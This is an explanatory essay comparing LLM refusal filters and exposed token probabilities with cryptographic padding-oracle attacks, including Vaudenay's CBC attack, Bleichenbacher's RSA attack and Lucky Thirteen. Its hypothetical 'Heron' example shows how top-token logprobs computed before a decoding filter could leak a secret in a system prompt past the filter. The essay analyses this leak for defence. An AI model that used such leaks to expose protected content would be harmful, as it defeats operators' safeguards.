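# Refusal filters, exposed token probabilities and the padding-oracle comparison

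## Tokens, probabilities and the three kinds of refusal filter

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and one of those pieces is added to the text. Companies put safeguards around these models to stop them from explaining how to make a nerve agent, reciting a copyrighted novel or revealing confidential instructions. Many of these safeguards check only the output text, but some services also show the caller the probabilities, and some let the caller choose the next piece. Does protected content leak through these features even when the safeguard blocks it in the text?

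Cryptography has a similar leak called the padding oracle, in which a server's harmless-looking error message about filler bytes lets an outsider recover encrypted text. How similar the two leaks are depends on the details of both systems, starting on the language-model side with how a model turns scores into words.

### From scores to text

A token is a word or part of a word. English tokens match words fairly closely, but words in other languages break into more tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

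Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. A formula called softmax turns the logits u₁, u₂, … uₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ)]

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens. The output distribution is the full set of probabilities at one step.

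The system then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Most systems instead sample at random according to the probabilities, so they pick "all" 44 times in 100 and "that" 8 times. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities by dividing the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. The system adds the sampled token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the system picks a special end token.

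Each distribution therefore depends on the tokens before it. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is there, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. The model calculates the next distribution in the same way whether it sampled "Charles" or the caller wrote it (a forced token).

Interfaces that show probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative logprobs. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, gives the example of a model that classifies a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The model answers "Neutral", with a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%. The next most likely answers are "Positive" at −4.8219 (0.8%) and "Negative" at −5.6293 (0.4%). Someone who sees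 this list learns not only the model's answer but also which answer came second and how far behind it was.

Logarithms are also handy for longer texts, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its steps:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The product shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that 50 tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of about 0.5%, and 100 such tokens about 0.0027%. When a model gives a long, exact passage from its training data a much higher probability than that, it has almost always memorised the passage.

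Cooper and colleagues used token probabilities to measure how much of 200 books had been memorised by 14 models with downloadable weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network). They computed the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of a book, would continue with exactly the next 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 had a probability of about 35%, or roughly one exact copy in every three attempts. The researchers calculated this without repeated sampling, by running the model once over the true passage and reading off the probability of each true token. This method requires having the passage already, so it can confirm that a known text is in the model but cannot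 by itself uncover an unknown one.

### Three things called a refusal filter

"Refusal filter" can mean the model's own tendency to refuse, a separate program that inspects the model's text, or a rule that intervenes while the model is generating text. All three can look identical to the user.

In trained refusal, the model's weights make a refusal the likely continuation of the conversation, and no separate component steps in. Developers train the model on example conversations in which the reply to a harmful request is a polite no; Jurafsky and Martin print one in which someone asks how to get another person's social security number. In a later stage, preference alignment, the training data pair a chosen reply with a rejected one, and training makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less so. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways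 of training refusal into three open models and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how the network computes a refusal.

Trained refusal thus changes the output distribution itself. But softmax gives some probability to every token with a finite logit, so training can make an unwanted answer very unlikely without reducing its probability to zero.

An output check is a separate program that reads the emitted text and passes or blocks it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs a system of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. That version judged inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Zhou, Leike and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a check that judges each reply together with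 the conversation around it, since a reply can look harmless on its own. The newer system also uses the model's internal activations. Its first stage, which needs little compute, checks them and passes suspicious exchanges on to a stronger classifier. The system still classifies exchanges and doesn't change the model's weights.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counts the model's own refusals separately from blocks by an outside safeguard called Jev. Jev checked each prompt before it reached the model and, for borderline prompts, checked the model's output too. The study recorded each outcome as an input blocked by Jev, a refusal by the model, an output blocked by Jev, or an answer that reached the user. With no outside safeguard, the model answered 349 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so its trained refusal stopped only about a third. With Jev in place,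 most refusals of harmless prompts came from Jev rather than the model. Refusal counts can include errors, since the study's keyword detector recorded a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

A decoding filter works during generation, replacing a forbidden token with another. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, designed one to stop models from copying their training text. At each step, the filter checks whether the proposed token would complete a run of words that occurs in the training data. If so, it suppresses that token and draws another. They contrast this with an output check they call retroactive censoring, which lets the model finish, rejects the whole output if it matches and tries again. If the model is confident enough in a memorised passage, every retry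 produces the same text and the user gets nothing.

To check every token quickly against hundreds of gigabytes of text, Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an item stored in it but occasionally reports one that is not there. For an 800-gigabyte training set, a filter holding only the runs of words that occur more than once took 1.6 gigabytes. The filter blocked exact copies, but the models still produced close paraphrases of memorised text, which is why the paper's title refers to a "false sense".

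Redrawing a token is mathematically the same as removing its probability before the draw and scaling up the rest. In code, this is a small change to the logits. vLLM, a popular program for running models as a service, has a module called *logits process* that sets the logits of words on a banned list to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so softmax gives a banned token zero probability.

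Of the three kinds of refusal filter, only trained refusal changes what the model computes. The output check and the decoding filter act on what the system emits. A decoding filter edits the token probabilities, but only after the model has computed them, so the weights would give the forbidden token the same probability the next time.

### What the safeguards protect

The protected content also varies. It can be harmful knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, or training text, such as a copyrighted novel or a private person's phone number. It can also be a secret in the prompt. Chatbot operators usually place a system prompt, a set of instructions that can be thousands of tokens long, before the user's input, and some prefer to keep it private. Finally, it can be an unlearned fact, which developers have tried to remove from a finished model by further training.

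Researchers can measure a leak exactly when the content has a fixed true value, such as a codename in a system prompt, a training passage, or an unlearned fact like someone's birthplace. A guess at any of these is right or wrong, so a researcher can look up the rank and probability of the true token.

Advice that the model would have to compose has no single correct text. Thousands of different texts could answer a dangerous question, and thousands of others would be just as fluent but wrong, so a high probability for an answer's opening words is weak evidence that the model would get the rest right. Some harmful knowledge does depend on a single name or quantity, however, and that part can be checked like a codename. An encrypted message has exactly one correct plaintext, so the padding-oracle comparison is initially more plausible for codenames and training passages than for advice.

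### The codename "Heron"

Suppose a company's assistant has a project's codename, Heron, in its system prompt and must not reveal it. A user asks what the project is called. Suppose also that "Heron" is a single token, that a decoding filter bans it, and that the system picks the most probable token still allowed.

| Next token | Probability computed by the model | Probability after the filter |
|---|---|---|
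| Heron | 0.70 | 0 |
| confidential | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| all others together | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The assistant outputs "confidential", so the filter has worked as far as the text is concerned. But if the service also returns a list of top tokens taken from the model's own distribution, "Heron" is first, with a logprob of about −0.36, and "confidential" is second, at −1.61.

The leak here depends on whether the service computes the list before or after the filter acts. If it does so afterward, "Heron" has a probability of zero and drops out. The vLLM user guide documents both arrangements. By default, the program returns logprobs from the model's raw output, before steps such as the "bad words" filter, and an operator who wants the values after filtering has to change a setting. Trained refusal would instead act on the 0.70 in the table. No formula can determine how far training lowers such a number,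 or whether the true answer still stands out among the remaining candidates.

The example shows that such a leak is possible, but its figures are invented, so it doesn't show whether real systems behave this way. One recent experiment supports at least the premise that visible scores can carry more information than the emitted word. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of simple objects to three models that accept images and asked for a one-word reply on whether a particular object was present. They then trained small classifiers to work out the object's properties from the logits behind that word. Using only the logits for "yes" and "no", the classifiers identified colour with 14% accuracy, against 12% by chance. With about 30 to 40 logits, accuracy rose to between 60% and 84%, depending on the model. When the researchers kept only the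 20 highest values for each reply, as many commercial interfaces do, accuracy fell to between 30% and 56%, still well above chance.

Some questions named the colour, which made it easier to recover, but the classifiers also picked up properties that the question left out. They had to be trained on labelled examples. About 100 were enough to beat chance, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000. No safeguard protected the colour of a cylinder, and none of the models refused anything, so the result does not show how a refusal affects the scores.

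## How a padding error reveals an encrypted message

The logits in that experiment came to dozens of numbers per reply. A padding oracle gives an attacker only one yes or no per question, on whether a decrypted message ends in correctly formed filler bytes. In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that enough of these answers reveal the whole message to someone who doesn't have the key. The attack exploits the way senders chain blocks of text together and fill up the last one, without breaking the cipher itself.

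### Blocks, chaining and padding

A block cipher scrambles a fixed number of bytes under a secret key. Older ciphers such as DES take 8 bytes at a time, and AES, the usual choice today, takes 16. For a given key, each input block produces a different output block, so someone with the key can run the cipher backwards. To anyone else the output looks random. Changing a single bit of the input changes the whole output block unpredictably, whether encrypting or decrypting.

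Most messages are longer than one block. If the sender encrypted each block separately, identical blocks of text would produce identical blocks of ciphertext (the encrypted text), and an eavesdropper could spot the repeats. Cipher block chaining, or CBC, avoids this by mixing each block of text with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it.

The mixing operation is XOR, written ⊕. It compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XOR undoes itself: mixing the same value in twice brings back the original, so if a ⊕ b = c, then c ⊕ b = a. With P for plaintext blocks, C for ciphertext blocks, and E and D for encryption and decryption under the secret key, the sender computes

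Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

and the receiver reverses it:

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

The first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies a starting block C₀, the initialisation vector, which often travels openly with the message.

The receiver decrypts Cᵢ to get an intermediate value, D(Cᵢ), then XORs that value with the previous ciphertext block. Only the first step requires the key, because anyone who intercepted the message can see the previous block. An eavesdropper who learned D(Cᵢ) could therefore recover the plaintext without the key.

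The equation also lets an outsider edit a message without reading it. Flipping one bit of Cᵢ₋₁ flips the same bit of Pᵢ. Vaudenay points out in *CBC Padding*, an earlier version of the paper, that replacing one ciphertext block modifies only two blocks of plaintext. The altered block decrypts to garbage, and the next block changes in exactly the positions the attacker chose.

Because the cipher takes only whole blocks, the sender has to fill up the last one. Under the padding rule that Vaudenay studied, a sender who needs n more bytes adds n bytes that each have the value n. The codename "Heron" is five letters long, so in an 8-byte block it needs three more bytes. In hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two base-16 digits, the padded block is

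48 65 72 6F 6E 03 03 03

A message one byte short of a full block gets a single 01. A message that already fills its last block gets an extra block of eight 08s, so the receiver always finds padding to remove. After decrypting, the receiver reads the last byte, checks that the message ends in that many bytes of that value, and strips them off. Valid endings are 01, 02 02, 03 03 03 and so on. Any other ending is an error.

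The standard from which Vaudenay took the padding rule described encryption but didn't clearly define decryption, so it left open what the receiver should do about a padding error. Many programs sent back an error message, which seems harmless because the message contains none of the plaintext. Vaudenay argued that even a receiver that sends no such message will usually reveal the error eventually, because it doesn't go on to process what it received.

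### Recovering one byte, then the rest

Suppose an attacker has intercepted an encrypted message and wants to read one 8-byte block of it, Y. The attacker also has X, the ciphertext block just before Y. The attacker doesn't have the key, but can send ciphertexts to the server that does and see whether it reports a padding error.

The attacker sends the server a message made of two blocks, R followed by Y. The server decrypts the second block to D(Y) ⊕ R and checks whether it ends in valid padding. D(Y) stays the same because Y and the key do, so the attacker controls the result through R. The attacker fills R with random bytes and tries one value after another for its last byte. Nearly all of these values produce invalid padding, and the server reports an error. One of the 256 possible values makes the decrypted block end in 01, which is valid padding.

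Say the server accepts the message when the last byte of R is 0x37 (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number). The last byte of D(Y), XORed with 0x37, must then be 0x01, so that intermediate byte is 0x37 ⊕ 0x01 = 0x36. In the real message, the byte in the same position of X is 0x5F. XORing the two gives the plaintext:

0x36 = 0011 0110

0x5F = 0101 1111

0x69 = 0110 1001

Computers store the letter "i" as 0x69, so the block ends in "i". The server decrypted only a forgery for the attacker, not the real message. The forgery decrypted to meaningless bytes with a valid ending, and the server's reaction showed that the ending was valid. The attacker then calculated the letter from that.

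The server would also accept an ending of 02 02, which can occur if the random byte before the last one happens to decrypt to 02. Vaudenay checks for this by changing that byte and sending the message again. The server still accepts the message if the padding was a single 01, because the changed byte isn't part of the padding, but rejects it if the padding was 02 02.

For the next byte, the attacker aims for an ending of 02 02. The last intermediate byte is now known to be 0x36, so setting the last byte of R to 0x36 ⊕ 0x02 = 0x34 makes the decrypted block end in 02 every time. The attacker then tries values for the second-to-last byte of R until the server accepts, and the same arithmetic gives the second-to-last letter. For the third letter the target is 03 03 03, and so on to the front of the block. With some invented values for X, the first three rounds might go like this:

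| Position in the block | Padding the attacker aims for | Byte of R that the server accepts | Intermediate byte | Byte of X | Plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 01 | 0x37 | 0x36 | 0x5F | 0x69, "i" |
| Second to last | 02 02 | 0xCD | 0xCF | 0xA4 | 0x6B, "k" |
| Third to last | 03 03 03 | 0x7F | 0x7C | 0x12 | 0x6E, "n" |

Five more rounds would complete the word "Helsinki".

Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs about 128 tries per byte on average. An 8-byte block therefore takes about 1,024 tries, and a message of N blocks takes about 1,024 × N. Guessing a whole block at once would mean searching 256⁸ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. The attack takes far fewer tries because the server's response shows whether the guess for a single byte is correct. The attacker can therefore find the eight bytes one at a time, and the tries for each byte add up instead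 of multiplying.

The attack recovers the text of a message but not the key, so the attacker has to repeat it for each new message. If the initialisation vector is secret, the attacker can't complete the XOR that would reveal the first block. But if two messages share the same secret vector, the attacker can still work out how their first blocks differ.

Changing the filler helps only a little. Some systems pad with zeros followed by the length, others with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, and Vaudenay found that a similar attack works on both. With random filler followed by a length byte, as in the remote-login protocol SSH2, the receiver has only the last byte to check, so the attacker can recover the last byte of every block but not the others.

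### What the attack needs

The padding rule is only one of the ingredients. The attack depends on five conditions:

- The plaintext stays fixed. Every question concerns the same hidden bytes, so a value that the attacker has ruled out stays ruled out.
- The attacker can alter the ciphertext with a predictable effect. CBC allows this through the XOR with the previous block. The receiver must also act on an altered message before noticing the change, which authenticated encryption is designed to prevent.
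- The attacker can ask again and again. A thousand questions per block is a small number for a computer, but only if the server keeps answering under the same key.
- The answer depends on the secret. A server that sent the same reply to every forgery, after the same delay, would reveal nothing.
- The attacker can recognise a right guess. The padding rule provides for this, because an accepted forgery must end in a value that the attacker already knows.

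None of the five requires a flaw in the cipher or a server that returns decrypted text. Vaudenay concluded that a standard can be insecure even if its ciphers are unbroken, and that analysts have to examine the whole environment in which a cipher runs.

### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA

Vaudenay had a model for this attack in Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, which used the same kind of yes-or-no answer against RSA. RSA is a public-key cipher, so anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt.

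RSA treats a message as a large number m and encrypts it as c = mᵉ mod n, where e and n are public and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The PKCS #1 standard added padding before the data, consisting of a 00 byte, a 02 byte, at least eight random nonzero bytes, and another 00 byte. If a decrypted message didn't have this format, the server would typically report an error.

The attacker can alter an RSA ciphertext predictably by multiplying it. If the attacker picks a number s and sends c × sᵉ mod n, the server decrypts this to m × s mod n. Usually the result has the wrong format. When the server accepts it, the attacker knows that m × s mod n begins with the bytes 00 02, which means that it lies in a known range:

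2B ≤ m × s mod n < 3B

B is 2 raised to the power 8(k − 2), and k is the length of n in bytes. An acceptance is consistent with only certain intervals of values for m. Each further acceptance with a different s rules out more values, until a single interval is left. From then on, the attacker can choose s so that each acceptance cuts the interval roughly in half, until it contains only one number, the message.

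Attacking RSA takes far more questions than attacking CBC. Bleichenbacher estimated that, for a common key size, only about one random ciphertext in 360,000 has the right format, and the attacker must find several of these before the halving can begin. He estimated that the whole attack takes about 2²⁰, or roughly a million, chosen ciphertexts. In his tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. He ran these tests against an oracle he had programmed himself, so they show that the mathematics works but not how a commercial server would have handled the traffic.

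Hal Finney checked three real servers that used SSL, the protocol then protecting web traffic, and told Bleichenbacher what he found. One verified only the padding format. Another also checked the message length and protocol version, but it sent different alerts for different failures, so the attack would still have worked. Only the third checked everything and leaked nothing through its alerts.

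Before this paper, many cryptographers regarded chosen-ciphertext attacks as a theoretical weakness, because they assumed a device that would decrypt anything and return the full result. Bleichenbacher's attack needed only one bit per ciphertext, which ordinary error handling supplied. He also noted that a strong authentication step later in the protocol doesn't help, because by then the attacker has already seen whether the padding was valid and can abandon the connection.

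### TLS 1.0 and the bomb oracle

TLS, the successor to SSL, was the obvious target for Vaudenay's attack. TLS 1.0 could use CBC with nearly the same padding rule, and it applied its protection against tampering in the wrong order. The sender first attached a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed from the message and a secret key that lets the receiver detect changes, and then added the padding and encrypted everything. The receiver therefore had to check and remove the padding before it could check the MAC. The server would reject a forgery with bad padding with the error "decryption_failed" and one with good padding with "bad_record_mac". The type of error therefore depended on whether the padding was valid, which was what the attacker wanted to know.

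In practice TLS 1.0 was still a poor oracle. *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999), the standard itself, made both errors fatal. After either one, the two sides must immediately close the connection and forget its keys. The next connection uses new keys, under which the server would decrypt the old block Y to something unrelated, so what the attacker has ruled out no longer helps. The standard also has the server encrypt its alerts, so an eavesdropper can't read which error occurred.

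Vaudenay called a system like this a bomb oracle. It either gives the favourable answer or "explodes", after which the attacker can't use it any more. An attacker has a 1/256 chance of reading the last byte of a block and a 1/65,536 chance of reading the last two, so they can't decrypt a message by working through the possibilities.

A bomb oracle can still confirm a guess for an attacker who has narrowed a message down to a few candidates, though it is nearly useless to one who knows nothing about the message. An attacker who suspects that the message ends in a particular string can build a forgery that has valid padding only if the suspicion is right. TLS also allowed padding much longer than one block, to hide the length of a message, so a single forgery could test a long string. Similar forgeries could test a guess about the length of the padding, which partly defeated the purpose of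 the long padding.

Vaudenay's model slightly favored the attacker. After one forgery succeeds, his test sends a second to rule out an accidental match, but under a strict reading of the standard, a wrong MAC also ends the session. An attacker would therefore get only one query per connection, whatever the result.

WTLS, a version of the protocol for mobile phones, sent its padding errors as unencrypted warnings and kept the session open. Phones at the time had little computing power, and setting up a new session took a lot of it, so the designers avoided ending sessions over errors. Vaudenay wrote that WTLS "perfectly implements the oracle", although some implementations limited the number of errors per session, and an attacker would often have had to get past the phone network's own encryption too.

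### Intercepting an email password

A year later, in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and a fourth researcher got round both obstacles in TLS. They targeted the password that the email program Outlook Express sent to its mail server through an encrypted connection.

Since the researchers couldn't read the encrypted alerts, they measured how long the server took to send them. The server can stop as soon as it finds bad padding, but if the padding is good, it goes on to compute the MAC over the whole message, which takes longer. They made their forgeries as long as the protocol allowed to increase this difference. On a local network, with two switches and a firewall in between, the server took an average of 23.63 milliseconds when the padding was right and 21.57 when it was wrong.

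Individual timings varied by nearly as much as the two-millisecond gap, so one measurement wasn't enough to tell the cases apart. The researchers kept timing each guess until the combined evidence passed a threshold for either case. They calculated that this took a fourth or a fifth as many measurements as using a fixed number for every guess.

The attack worked despite the closed connections because Outlook Express logged in again every time it checked for mail, and separately for each folder. The program detected the errors but kept logging in. Each login had new keys and different ciphertext, but the password was always the same and in the same place. An attacker could therefore make one query per connection and carry the results over to the next. The attack required the same plaintext each time, but not the same key.

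Passwords are also easier to guess than random bytes. The researchers took a dictionary with 712,786 words of eight letters and tried the likeliest letters first. On average they needed 31 guesses for a whole word, against 1,028 for a random block. Since each guess needed several timings and each timing used up a connection, the real cost was higher:

| Hidden block | Connections for a 50% chance of success | Connections for a 99% chance |
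|---|---|---|
| Eight-letter dictionary word | 166 | 380 |
| Eight random bytes | 4,239 | 11,335 |

Canvel and colleagues reported that they could intercept a password in less than an hour, a figure that holds under favourable circumstances. With five mail folders and a check every minute, 166 connections take about half an hour and give an even chance of recovering the password, provided it is in the dictionary. At Outlook Express's default of one check every five minutes, the same number would take almost three hours. The researchers also had to configure the server to offer only CBC ciphers, because Outlook Express preferred a different type. The last few letters of the password sometimes shared a block with the MAC, which changed each time, so the attack couldn't recover them.

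The experiment showed that making the error messages identical was not enough. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, had already switched to sending the same message for both errors after Vaudenay's warning, but the researchers found that the timing difference remained and was even easier to see than in earlier versions. Some people told them that this was a programming mistake and that TLS itself was sound. They replied that if the flaw could survive a year after its publication, in software already updated in response to it, the protocol was too easy to get wrong. According to The Register (2003), OpenSSL versions 0.9.6i and 0.9.7a no longer had the problem.

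### Web applications

Ending the session after an error protects a network connection, but many web applications have no such session. A web server handles each request separately, so developers often store the state of a user's visit in the user's browser, as an encrypted cookie or a hidden field that comes back with the next request. That user may be an attacker, who can alter the ciphertext and resend it any number of times. Developers also tend to use one key for everything and keep it unchanged, so all five conditions can hold at once.

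Rizzo and Duong looked for such cases eight years after Vaudenay's paper and found that they were common (*Practical Padding Oracle Attacks*, 2010). One was JavaServer Faces, a toolkit for building web pages. Its specification advised developers to protect the stored state against tampering, but they knew of no version that did so. By default, the toolkit's error page named bad padding as the cause. Turning off the error messages didn't solve the problem, because the toolkit ignored extra blocks at the end of a valid state. An attacker could append forged blocks and see whether the usual page came back, which would show that the padding was valid.

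They found the same weakness in some CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In the vulnerable systems, the web page contained the correct answer in encrypted form, and a program on the server decrypted it to draw the picture. When given a modified ciphertext, the program drew a picture of nonsense if the padding was valid and returned an error or nothing if it wasn't. An attacker's computer could use this difference to decrypt the answer without having to read the distorted words in the picture, which was supposed to be the hard part.

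Rizzo and Duong also used the oracle to forge encrypted messages. The receiver computes the plaintext as D(Y) ⊕ X, so once the oracle has revealed D(Y) for some block Y, the attacker can choose X to produce any text. The chosen X will decrypt to garbage, but the attacker can fix that by using the oracle to find D(X) and then choosing the block before X, and so on back to the beginning of the message. A server that assumes only the key's owner can produce meaningful ciphertext will then trust the forgery.

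In *Cryptography in the Web*, published the following year, Duong and Rizzo applied both techniques to ASP.NET, a Microsoft framework that ran an estimated quarter of all websites. Here the oracle was the status code that web servers attach to every reply. The server returned code 500, a general server error, when the padding was invalid, and code 404, "not found", when the padding was valid but the decrypted text didn't name an existing file. An attacker who forged a request for a site's configuration file could obtain the site's secret keys and then log in as any user. This took 18,432 requests on average, 2,048 for the padding oracle and the rest for trial and error over the first two characters of the forged text.

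The same framework had a second leak that didn't involve padding. If the decrypted text began with the letter "T", one component sent that text back to the user with some characters garbled. Because this returned whole blocks of text instead of one bit per request, the average number of requests an attack needed fell to 1,894. Microsoft's first workaround addressed only the padding errors, and a later patch fixed both leaks.

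## How cryptographers closed the leak

Microsoft's need for a second patch was typical. For more than a decade after Vaudenay's paper, developers kept removing whatever signal the latest attack had used, and researchers kept finding another. The fix that lasted was to check a message for tampering before doing anything else with it.

### New padding and new modes

Vaudenay had already ruled out several repairs. The sender could put the filler in the first block instead of the last, but this helps only if the initialisation vector stays secret, and the sender has to know the message's length before encrypting. Running CBC twice doesn't help, because the attacker can send forgeries of three blocks instead of two and recover the text in much the same way.

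A variant called HCBC came with a security proof but did even worse than ordinary CBC, where the attacker never learns a key. HCBC scrambles each ciphertext block with a secret key before mixing it into the next block of text. Vaudenay showed that for one natural way of scrambling, a padding oracle reveals this key, after which the usual attack works.

Black and Urtubia examined eight padding rules in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (2002). Six of them leaked something to an attacker with a padding oracle, in widely varying amounts. One common rule adds a single 1 bit and fills the rest of the block with 0 bits. Under this rule, every block is valid except one of all zeros. To get an error, the attacker has to guess the whole block at once, which is hopeless for unknown text. But an attacker who suspects that the block contains a standard greeting or a familiar file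 header can check that guess.

The other two rules removed the oracle. In one, the sender pads with copies of any byte that differs from the last byte of the message, and the receiver strips the run of identical bytes at the end. Every block is then valid, so the receiver never has a padding error to report.

Black and Urtubia then described a different oracle that defeats even these rules. It arises when a relay decrypts incoming messages and encrypts them again with a cipher that doesn't pad. Anyone who watches the outgoing traffic can see how long each message is without its padding. If the incoming messages are padded with a 1 bit followed by 0 bits, the length shows where the last 1 bit is. The attacker flips that bit to 0 by altering the ciphertext and sends the message again, and the new length gives the position of the next 1 bit. The attack takes one query for each 1 bit in the block,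 or about 64 for a random 16-byte block. Vaudenay's method takes about 2,000 because each answer is only a yes or no instead of a position.

Cryptographers concluded that designers would probably never find every harmful oracle in a real system. All the attacks depended on the attacker's ability to change the ciphertext with a predictable effect on the plaintext, so the cryptographers proposed removing that ability. Replacing CBC with a stream cipher, which XORs the text with a long run of random-looking bits, wouldn't remove it. Flipping a bit of a stream cipher's ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so the attacks work whenever the sender pads.

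### One error for every failure

Meanwhile, TLS developers tried to remove the oracle. In December 2001, OpenSSL began reporting bad padding and a wrong MAC with the same error. In his notes *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), the OpenSSL developer Bodo Möller warned that the server's log file could still reveal the difference. An attacker who wasn't allowed to open the file might still be able to tell the errors apart by how much it grew.

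After Canvel and colleagues measured the difference in timing, OpenSSL started computing the MAC even when the padding was wrong. The notes describe the resulting timing as "(nearly) uniform". Ten years later, AlFardan and Paterson showed in *Lucky Thirteen* that the small remaining difference was enough for an attack.

The difference comes from how much data the MAC has to cover. A common MAC in TLS, HMAC-SHA1, processes data in chunks of 64 bytes, and the last chunk has room for only 55 bytes of data. TLS also includes 13 bytes of header information in the calculation, which gave the attack its name. Suppose a forgery decrypts to 64 bytes, of which the server takes 20 to be the MAC tag. The rest depends on the padding:

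| Padding that the server finds | Bytes the MAC covers | Chunks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, so the server treats the message as unpadded | 64 − 20 + 13 = 57 | 2 |
| One valid byte | 64 − 20 − 1 + 13 = 56 | 2 |
| Two valid bytes | 64 − 20 − 2 + 13 = 55 | 1 |

When the padding has two valid bytes, the server processes one fewer chunk and sends its error message slightly earlier. AlFardan and Paterson put the difference at a few hundred processor clock cycles, well under a millionth of a second. The difference in the 2003 experiment was two thousandths of a second.

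Because the signal was so small, an attacker on the same local network as the server needed about 2²³ (8.4 million) sessions to recover one block, and the same text had to appear in the same place in every session. For text in base64, a common encoding that uses only 64 different characters, the number fell to 2¹⁹ (about 524,000). If the attacker already knew one of the last two bytes of a block, 2¹³ (8,192) sessions were enough for each further byte. The attack recovered full plaintext from OpenSSL but at most four bits of the last byte of each block from GnuTLS, another TLS library. AlFardan and Paterson didn't consider the attack in that form a significant danger to ordinary users. But they traced it to the TLS specification, so even software that followed the official advice could be vulnerable.

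Adding random delays doesn't work, because an attacker can take more measurements and average the delays out. Developers patched the libraries so that decryption took the same time in every case, but this needs careful programming. AlFardan and Paterson recommended replacing CBC in TLS with authenticated encryption, which combines encryption with a check for tampering.

### Checking for tampering first

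TLS had a MAC from the start, but applied it before the padding and the encryption. *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC*, a 2013 post on the security blog ImperialViolet, says TLS "famously did it the wrong way round" and recommends always applying authentication after encryption.

Vaudenay at first thought that full authentication was overkill. A simpler option was to pad the message, append a hash (a short fingerprint that anyone can compute) and encrypt the result. The cryptographer David Wagner found a flaw. If an attacker can get the sender to add chosen text after a secret, the attacker can guess the secret, compute the hash that would fit the guess and have the sender include it. The attacker then cuts off the encrypted message right after that hash. If the receiver accepts the shortened message, the guess was right. A MAC prevents this because the attacker can't compute it without the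 key.

Vaudenay proposed authenticating the padded message and having the receiver check its authenticity before looking at the padding. SSH2 already worked this way when its optional MAC was switched on. Vaudenay believed the scheme was secure but had no proof.

Black and Urtubia recommended encrypting first and computing the MAC over the ciphertext, which lets the receiver check the MAC without decrypting anything. An attacker can still send altered messages and see the responses, but practically all of these messages are rejected, whatever their padding would have been. Adding authentication slowed encryption only slightly even in 2002, when a combined mode called OCB ran about 6.5% slower than CBC alone. The receiver still has to check the MAC first, because decrypting the message and stripping the padding before the check recreates the padding oracle.

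TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, allows only authenticated encryption. Its decryption function returns either the plaintext or an error, with no separate integrity check. After any decryption error, the receiver must send the same alert and end the connection. Senders can still add padding to hide a message's length, but the padding is inside the protected data, so the receiver sees it only after decryption has succeeded. RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (July 2026) announced a revised standard that replaces the earlier specifications of TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3.

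### Why the proofs missed the attack

In 2001, the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk published a proof that seemed to cover TLS. He showed that computing the MAC before encrypting is not secure in general but is secure with CBC, and concluded that the usual implementations were safe. But two years later, Canvel and colleagues recovered passwords sent over TLS.

The usual standard for such proofs is security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, which cryptographers define as a game. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them and has to tell which one was encrypted. The attacker can also ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic resources does noticeably better than guessing. This attacker looks much stronger than Vaudenay's, who gets only one bit per question, so a scheme that meets this standard should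 also withstand a padding oracle.

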